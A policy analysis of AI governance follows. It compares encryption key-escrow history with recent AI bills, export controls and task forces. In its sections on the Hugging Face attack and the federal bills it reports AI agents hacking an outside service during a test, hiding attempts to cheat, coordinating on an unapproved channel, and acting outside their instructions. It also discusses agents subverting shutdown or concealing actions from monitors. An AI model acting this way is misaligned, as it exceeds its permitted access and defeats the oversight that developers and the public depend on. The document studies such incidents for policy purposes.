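Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government technology. Then academics with public funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would be able to read fewer of them.

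The NSA first tried to stop the funding, then warned a professional body that a conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules. Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency changed course and opened talks with universities, and the two sides agreed on a limited role for national-security review. Vermeer thinks this agreement later collapsed partly because the government stopped involving the private sector, just as banks and online shops were starting to depend on encryption.

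In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones. It was meant to protect callers from everyone except investigators with legal authority:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
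3. The chip also transmitted the temporary key in a locked form that only someone with the chip's permanent key could open.
4. Investigators with authorisation to listen would get both halves of the permanent key, unlock the temporary one and decode the call.

Leaving a copy of a key with a third party is called key escrow. Use of the chip was voluntary, but the government hoped that its own purchases would help make the chip a standard. It also offered easier export approval for products with key escrow.

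The NSA kept the chip's encryption method secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge. Even so, in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way for users to bypass the escrow feature and keep the encryption, so criminals could have used the chip without the government being able to decrypt their messages.

Congress had asked for an independent study of encryption policy, which the National Research Council published in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Congress had closed its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, a year earlier. The council advised the government to promote widespread use of encryption because the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the council also found arms-control law inadequate for regulating encryption in an information society. It suggested that the government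 try key escrow on its own communications before pressing it on others. The council noted that nearly three years after announcing Clipper, the administration was still debating what "properly escrowed" meant.

By then the administration was promoting "key recovery", a broader idea that let private companies hold the keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, examined it in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They explained in the updated edition (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) that the danger came from the government's requirements, whatever the design. Officials wanted access to all encrypted data, without the owner's knowledge, at any hour and almost immediately.

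A company that fears losing its own data can keep a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, but police who need a key almost at once cannot wait for the bank to open. They would have to get keys over a network linking many police agencies with many key holders, which thieves and corrupt employees could exploit. Splitting each key between two holders, or spreading the keys among many companies, would not remove this danger. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that the government's specifications dealt with only the easier half of the problem. They ensured that officials could get a key when authorised, but gave no method for ensuring that nobody else could.

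The eleven experts did not assess how much key recovery would help the police, and they took no position on any particular bill. They left it to the plan's supporters to show that its benefits justified the risks and the costs, which could reach many billions of dollars. Some of them worked for technology companies, which generally wanted fewer controls, but the group's reasoning was public, so anyone could check it. A year later, they knew of no published reply that addressed its substance.

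Their criticism was only one reason the plan failed. Few people bought the telephones. Customers could get encryption without escrow, and foreign buyers had little reason to want equipment that the US government could unlock. In October 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, had already said that the government had no "ability to control computers which are available on the mass retail markets". The administration would have needed Congress to make escrow mandatory, and industry and civil-liberties groups opposed the plan. Legislation and free-speech lawsuits also weakened the export controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years of the council's report.

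The export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined users still got it. They also did damage that continued after their repeal. Companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards so they could sell abroad, and Vermeer reports that researchers were still finding security flaws linked to this practice in 2023. A universal key-recovery system would probably have been even harder to undo, because companies would have had to replace equipment and someone would have had to guard the old keys for years.

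Rejecting escrow also had a downside, since investigators still complain that they cannot read some criminals' messages. The experts had shown that escrow was a dangerous way to help investigators, but not that the investigators' problem was unimportant.

### Who is allowed to find the mistake

In their 2018 reassessment of Collingridge, Genus and Stirling stress that correcting a mistake also depends on someone being free to discover it. Collingridge thought officials often fail to notice experts' biases because well-funded interests can buy more expertise, a few people can dominate a field, and secrecy can protect important facts from criticism. His example of a dominant expert was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

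Secrecy hurt Clipper, but fortunately people outside the government knew enough to test the chip anyway. Asilomar was more open, but a small group of specialists decided which questions mattered. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy. On this view, a government should worry when all its advisers agree and nobody else can examine the evidence.

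Genus and Stirling also note that he did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. They find his preference for small steps hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which need rapid and far-reaching change. They conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is "by democracy itself".

Cambridge's review board is a good example of this, but the process took about eight months from the first hearing to an ordinance. Leading AI systems can change a great deal in that time. A public process for AI would therefore have to begin before each new model was ready, or set rules that did not depend on one model's abilities.

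### Comparing the two cases

| | Recombinant DNA | Key escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the knowledge | Mostly university biologists, who published their work | The NSA in secret, and independent cryptographers in public |
| How reversible the rule was | The NIH could amend its guidelines | Easy to drop while few people used it, but very hard once it was part of the world's communications |
| How fast evidence came | Within a few years, through experiments | Within about a year for the flaw in the chip; outsiders could analyse the wider risks before anyone built the system |
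| How many had to comply | Laboratories, many of which depended on one funder | Potentially every maker and user of encryption |

The table doesn't show whether people wanted the rule. Leading biologists had asked for restrictions, and a laboratory that followed them could continue most of its work. Most users of encryption gained nothing from escrow. The biologists' willingness may explain the guidelines' success as much as the flexible design does, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

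### Where advanced AI differs

In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical applications, and the scientists at Asilomar agreed to give their safer bacteria and DNA carriers to any interested researcher. AI developers, by contrast, already sell their systems and keep many of their methods secret. Academics therefore know less about the leading models than biologists knew about one another's experiments. A voluntary pause would also be harder to arrange, because a company that paused could lose business to one that didn't.

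Governments also have no equivalent of the NIH's grants, because private investors fund most advanced AI. A government could include safety conditions in its contracts to buy AI and revise them without a new law. But the Clinton administration also hoped to set a standard through its purchases, and the rest of the market did not follow. Such conditions will probably work best where developers cannot easily replace the government as a customer, as may be the case in defence.

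Evidence about AI may also become outdated sooner. Biologists' findings about one strain of *E. coli* remained useful because the strain changed little, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. The work on Clipper is more encouraging, since one successful attack was enough to show that the chip did not do what the government intended. Outside experts with access to an AI system can similarly show that a safeguard fails, though showing that one works is much harder.

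Vermeer suggests that governments match their approach to the kind of AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit systems that could do great harm and need scarce physical resources, while the approach taken to genetic engineering may suit dangerous systems that are easy to obtain. He advises caution about copying the government's approach to encryption, partly because knowledge and software are harder to control than physical equipment.

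The same AI model can move between these categories, though. Training it takes scarce chips, but once its developer publishes the weights, people can copy it almost as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s. A government could then still relax a rule that proved too strict, as the NIH did, but tightening one that proved too weak would achieve little.

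## What has early engagement on human control of AI produced?

Officials and legislators began writing about the control of AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. For most of the next decade they studied the problem and asked companies to cooperate. Legal duties are much more recent, and a real failure of control tested them in July 2026.

### The reports of 2016 and 2017

The White House and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee both published reports on AI in October 2016. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, President Obama's advisers agreed with most industry experts that AI with general, human-like intelligence was at least decades away. They concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified. It should tackle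 existing safety and security problems and fund research on longer-term ones. They also wanted companies to tell the government when AI was close to important milestones.

This was a sensible way to act without settling the dispute, but it relied on companies to volunteer the warning. The administration left office three months later, and no president required developers to report large training runs until Executive Order 14110 in 2023.

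The British MPs thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. On control, they asked for ways to verify that a system works as intended. They recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. The government instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2017, which worked mostly on questions such as biased algorithms and online targeting. Britain had no public body testing the most capable models until 2023.

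The European Parliament went furthest when it voted in February 2017, by 396 to 123, to ask the European Commission for new laws on robotics. In the resolution, Parliament acknowledged that AI might one day surpass human intellectual capacity, and a model licence in the annex told designers to build in "kill switches". But most of the public argument was about a suggestion that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it.

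The Parliament's idea of an off switch lasted longer. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest, almost 11 years after the resolution. The Parliament was also thinking largely of robots, which someone can walk up to and switch off, whereas an AI agent may run on many servers at once.

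### SB 1047

California had the first serious legislative fight over whether to regulate advanced AI before anyone had seen a catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The developer of a model above the bill's threshold would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- be able to shut down promptly every copy under its control;
- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted version;
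- pay for an independent audit every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Much of the dispute was about the duty to take reasonable care. If researchers cannot measure a model's dangers, a developer can hardly know in advance what a court will consider careful enough. But courts apply the same standard to other new products, and a developer that has no idea whether its model could cause a catastrophe has a weak case for releasing it.

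In August, legislators amended the bill to drop a planned state agency and largely prevent the attorney general from suing before harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that the federal government should set the rules.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings or for important decisions. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

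Small reasoning models soon arrived and supported his point about size. His point about risky settings has held up less well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested by their developer, not making decisions in a hospital or a bank.

### From expert advice to SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released the final California report in June.

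In their report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They set out eight principles and described the general approach as "trust but verify", which means letting companies draw on their own expertise while giving outsiders ways to check the companies' safety claims. None of the principles calls for a shutdown capability or state approval of models before release.

In July 2025 Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, which until then had mainly dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The new version included many of the working group's ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

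| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 enacted |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish more about safety, security and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; every covered developer must publish a report with each new model |
| Developers should be more open about how they acquire training data | Nothing, though a separate state law requires summaries of training data |
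| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; testers get no protection |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks |
| Developers should report harmful events | They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
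| Thresholds should fit the policy's goals and be easy to update | The thresholds are fixed; a state department suggests changes each year from 2027 |

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. The law does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

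The extra year produced a law, SB 53, that Anthropic endorsed and that met much less opposition, which people who favour waiting can cite. The law was probably easier to accept because it required much less of developers. Nobody had found a better way to identify dangerous models, and SB 53 still selects models by size, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the bill Newsom had criticised for doing so.

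It is hard to say what the reporting has achieved. The published part includes safety frameworks, which most of the large developers had already released voluntarily, but a company can now be fined for ignoring its own. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about what a passage in the framework meant. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the company had published commitments they could compare with its behaviour.

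The incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised summaries of the incidents until January 2027. So after most of a year, the public could not tell how many incidents developers had reported or whether the state had acted on them.

New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois law restores the independent audits that California left out.

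### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a week after governments had met in Geneva to discuss AI. The UN panel's first report, which governments had at the meeting, described laboratory cases of models breaking safety instructions and recognising when they were being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the agents' behaviour to two warning signs from an existing framework. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which a system tries to gain access to computers or data it has no legitimate reason to use. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal in training that differs from the one its developers intended.

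Ordinary security failures also contributed. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the UN panel's brief, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. So the general danger and some of the remedies were known beforehand, but outsiders did not know how well OpenAI had sealed off this test, and no agency had a duty to check.

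According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI had made this public by 23 July, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

No general federal law on AI safety required OpenAI to report any of this. California's SB 53 did apply to the company, but its definition of a critical safety incident fits the attack badly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than to provoke deception,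 and the agents concealed attempts to cheat, so a regulator could argue that this provision applied. Reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models on the market to report serious incidents. It is less clear whether this requirement covers models still in testing. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

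The vetoed SB 1047 would have fitted the case better, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But its 72-hour reporting deadline would have started only once OpenAI knew about the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly within about that time anyway. The attorney general would probably not have learned of it any sooner, though the state would have had a formal report and a yearly audit to compare it with.

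The slowest step was OpenAI's discovery of what its own agents had done, a week after the attack ended. A reporting duty cannot shorten that delay unless the law also makes developers monitor their tests. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists other cases that came to light afterwards, in which OpenAI's system got into four more publicly available services and a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty evaluations behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April, so some of those break-ins may have gone unnoticed for months.

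Governments also depended on the developer for the details. In late August METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had engaged to review the agents' behaviour, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This finding was important because a safeguard that works on one agent may fail when hundreds share what they find. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that METR had agreed to answer a limited set of questions, not to investigate the causes in full. After an aircraft accident, by contrast, public investigators can demand the evidence.

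The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. It defines loss of control as a situation where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition Bengio and colleagues use, because it includes cases where people might later regain control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. Today's safeguards might fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

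### Three federal bills

The attack gave Congress a concrete example. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it did more to build support for action there than anything except the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. By December 2026, members had introduced three main bills on the control of advanced AI, but none had become law.

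| Bill | What it would mainly require | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers can shut their systems down, and do so if the government orders it | The developer can find every copy, and the system cannot evade the shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and independent verification | An outsider can judge whether the safeguards are good enough |
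| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | Officials can recognise a forbidden system, and developers can remove dangerous capabilities |

The lack of reliable control methods, which the UN panel noted in July, affects some parts of the bills much more than others.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts, and to report any incident within 15 days. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could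 ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

A developer that runs the system on its own machines can meet much of this with existing methods. It has to keep track of every copy and be able to disconnect it. Under the bill, officials would also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. These steps would matter if a hospital or power company relied on a model that the government wanted to stop.

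The switch is least certain to work in the cases that most worry the sponsors. Their definition of loss of control includes a system subverting its shutdown mechanism or gaining access to its own weights. A law can require a switch, but nobody can yet guarantee that a more capable agent won't copy itself elsewhere before the switch is used. Concealment causes a similar problem for reporting. Hiding an action from a monitoring system counts as an incident, but the 15-day reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of it, so it never begins if the agent hides the action successfully.

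The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without such an exclusion, developers would have to report every failure they deliberately provoke in the laboratory. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the attack. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, so the sponsors probably did not have this case in mind.

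#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on the same day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three levels of duty. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents. Those that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those that spend at least $10 billion would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The two higher levels also have revenue thresholds.

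Most of these duties do not depend on solving the control problem. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised or secured its model weights, even if nobody knows how to make an agent fully reliable. The bill's definition of a critical incident also includes loss of control even if no one is injured, so it probably covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face more clearly than SB 53 does.

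Judging whether safeguards are adequate is much harder. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so someone has to estimate that risk. Experts' estimates differ enormously, and a model that can detect tests may behave well only while it is being tested. Verifiers could still expose careless companies, but they could not certify that a highly autonomous system will stay under control.

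If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Such short expiry dates suit emergency powers. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of property damage, so the government might have been unable to use this power in July.

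The bill would give most of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the official's duties, which would include licensing verifiers, reviewing confidential reports, updating thresholds and advising on emergency orders. Without enough technical staff, the office would have to rely heavily on what the companies tell it.

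The original bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

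#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the bill defines this as AI that surpasses people's cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department would adjust every year.

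A ban requires less of control research in one way, because nobody has to control a system that nobody builds. But officials must be able to recognise a forbidden system. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, under which a system could qualify by matching human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some existing models can probably deceive people, so whether the ban covers products now in use could depend on the department's interpretation.

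According to the summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Developers can train a model to stop doing something in tests, but they cannot reliably show that the capability is gone. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would be possible only if people still controlled it. The Standard reports that companies could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, which could delay safety repairs unless the law made an exception.

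Some employees at leading AI companies support the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a software engineer at Google DeepMind says the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that a ban would mean losing medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. Whether the ban is worth those losses depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe is.

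#### What might pass

The new Democratic majorities make action more likely, but the 56 Democratic senators are four short of the 60 votes needed, and President Trump opposes mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches could win that much support. He thinks stricter measures will probably require another shock at least as great as the attack on Hugging Face.

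He therefore wants people to draft good laws before the next emergency, when angry legislators who know less about AI may rush to punish the companies. The kill-switch bill's exclusion for structured testing is the kind of detail Congress could fix now.

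## What has early engagement on security produced?

Congress has passed no law on the control of advanced AI, but the US government has acted on security using its existing power over exports. In June 2026 it used that power to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, ten days after President Trump signed an order that promised developers a voluntary process.

### Stolen weights and AI attackers

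A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Police also cannot recover every copy the way they could recover a stolen prototype.

Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months, which gives the developer much longer to spot it. This limit doesn't stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a disk, so developers also have to restrict who can reach them. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a great many questions and training their own model on the answers.

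The theft of a model is permanent, but some of the harm may fade. A stolen model becomes less useful for cyberattacks once defenders have patched the flaws it can find, so delaying a theft by a year has some value. Defenders have no equivalent patch if the model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The other security problem is that a model may be able to carry out cyberattacks even if nobody steals it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic says the model has found thousands of these flaws. At first the company gave access only to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology firms, so that they could secure important software. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June. Such a release gives defenders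 a head start, provided nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

### Why a developer may spend too little

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales and everyone else $10 billion in damage from attacks. Extra security costing $200 million would cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. On these invented figures, the extra security would save the developer an expected $50 million and society as a whole an expected $550 million. A developer that counts only its own losses will not buy it, although the public would want it to.

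Lawsuits could close some of this gap, but victims would have to prove that their attacker had used the stolen model. Security also slows research, because people who need permission to access the weights run fewer experiments. A competitor with looser rules may then get ahead.

Developers have good reason to guard their models, since a competitor could turn a stolen one into a product. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview even though no law required it to. But announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release is also good publicity. A commentator in Axios' *AI+ Government* thinks the companies are right to raise alarms but also profit from promoting what their models can do. That is a reason for governments to be able to test the companies' claims themselves.

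### Why governments moved sooner on security

Officials had been writing about the control of AI since 2016, but they had few tools for it. For security, they already had computer crime laws, export controls and intelligence agencies that understood hacking. The evidence of security risks is also easier to accept, because anyone who doubts that a model can break into a system can watch it do so. Forecasts of losing control of future systems are still disputed.

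Politics also helped, because an administration that had promised not to burden AI companies could present security as defence against foreign enemies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes the Trump administration as governing AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security, infrastructure and procurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from "AI safety" under President Biden to "AI security". These reasons made security an easier place to start, but they don't make it more urgent than control.

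### Executive Order 14409

Trump postponed the order in May and signed it on 2 June. The draft had asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the final version cut this to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory".

The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following process:

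1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

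The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release like that of Mythos Preview. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

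The section on model releases cannot be used to require licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if a major developer stays out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models and their flaws also give hackers a new target.

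The order does much less about theft. It calls for safeguards on models while the government holds them but sets no standard for the developers' own security. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs security agencies to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI, through measures such as joint testing and technical support. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most capable unpublished weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but lets them decide how strong the protection should be. American policy has thus done less about theft, which can't be undone, than about cyberattacks, where later patches can help.

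### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic itself announced the June export controls on the day it received them. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and to be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all customers.

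The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks.

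Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no evidence against its account, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. If Anthropic was right, attackers could have used another model, and the ban mainly deprived defenders of a good tool. If the jailbreak did unlock abilities that other models lacked, a quick suspension was reasonable.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5. According to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw, reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models.

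The government can act within a day when it is worried, as Dean Ball had predicted. But export law is a poor tool against jailbreaks because it sorts users by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would require collecting more personal data and wouldn't stop domestic attackers.

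OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. The White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. OpenAI did so but objected to making this the usual arrangement.

### The White House accord and the task force

Officials finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline. They briefed a group of companies three days later and said they would not publish the framework.

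The next step came on 29 September, when the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the signatories committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists cyberattacks among the main risks the accord covers. The accord appears to have no legal force, and its value depends largely on how strict the outside auditors are.

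On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action, before it had formally met, was to tell AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Ashley Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Semafor, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise the president, which takes it to 12 February 2027 unless it gets an extension. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas the advisers will review:

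- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- model control and accountability.

The third area adds control to a programme that began with security. But the advisers are not well placed to judge the companies. According to MediaPost's *Amid AI Shakeup, Trump Names Big Tech Advisory Panel*, the council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both signed the accord for their companies, and they will help to review risks from an industry they lead.

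The task force is also planning a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official and vice chair of the task force, will build it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter includes the question of whether the law should compel companies to report. For now, compliance with the October instruction seems to depend on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

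Someone will have to decide which jailbreaks to report. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a duty to report them all would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. A better rule might cover jailbreaks that work across many tasks, or that unlock abilities no public model offers. Officials would still need the skill to identify these.

It isn't clear how far the task force wants to go. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The White House said the task force's first formal meeting did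 not discuss new laws or rules.

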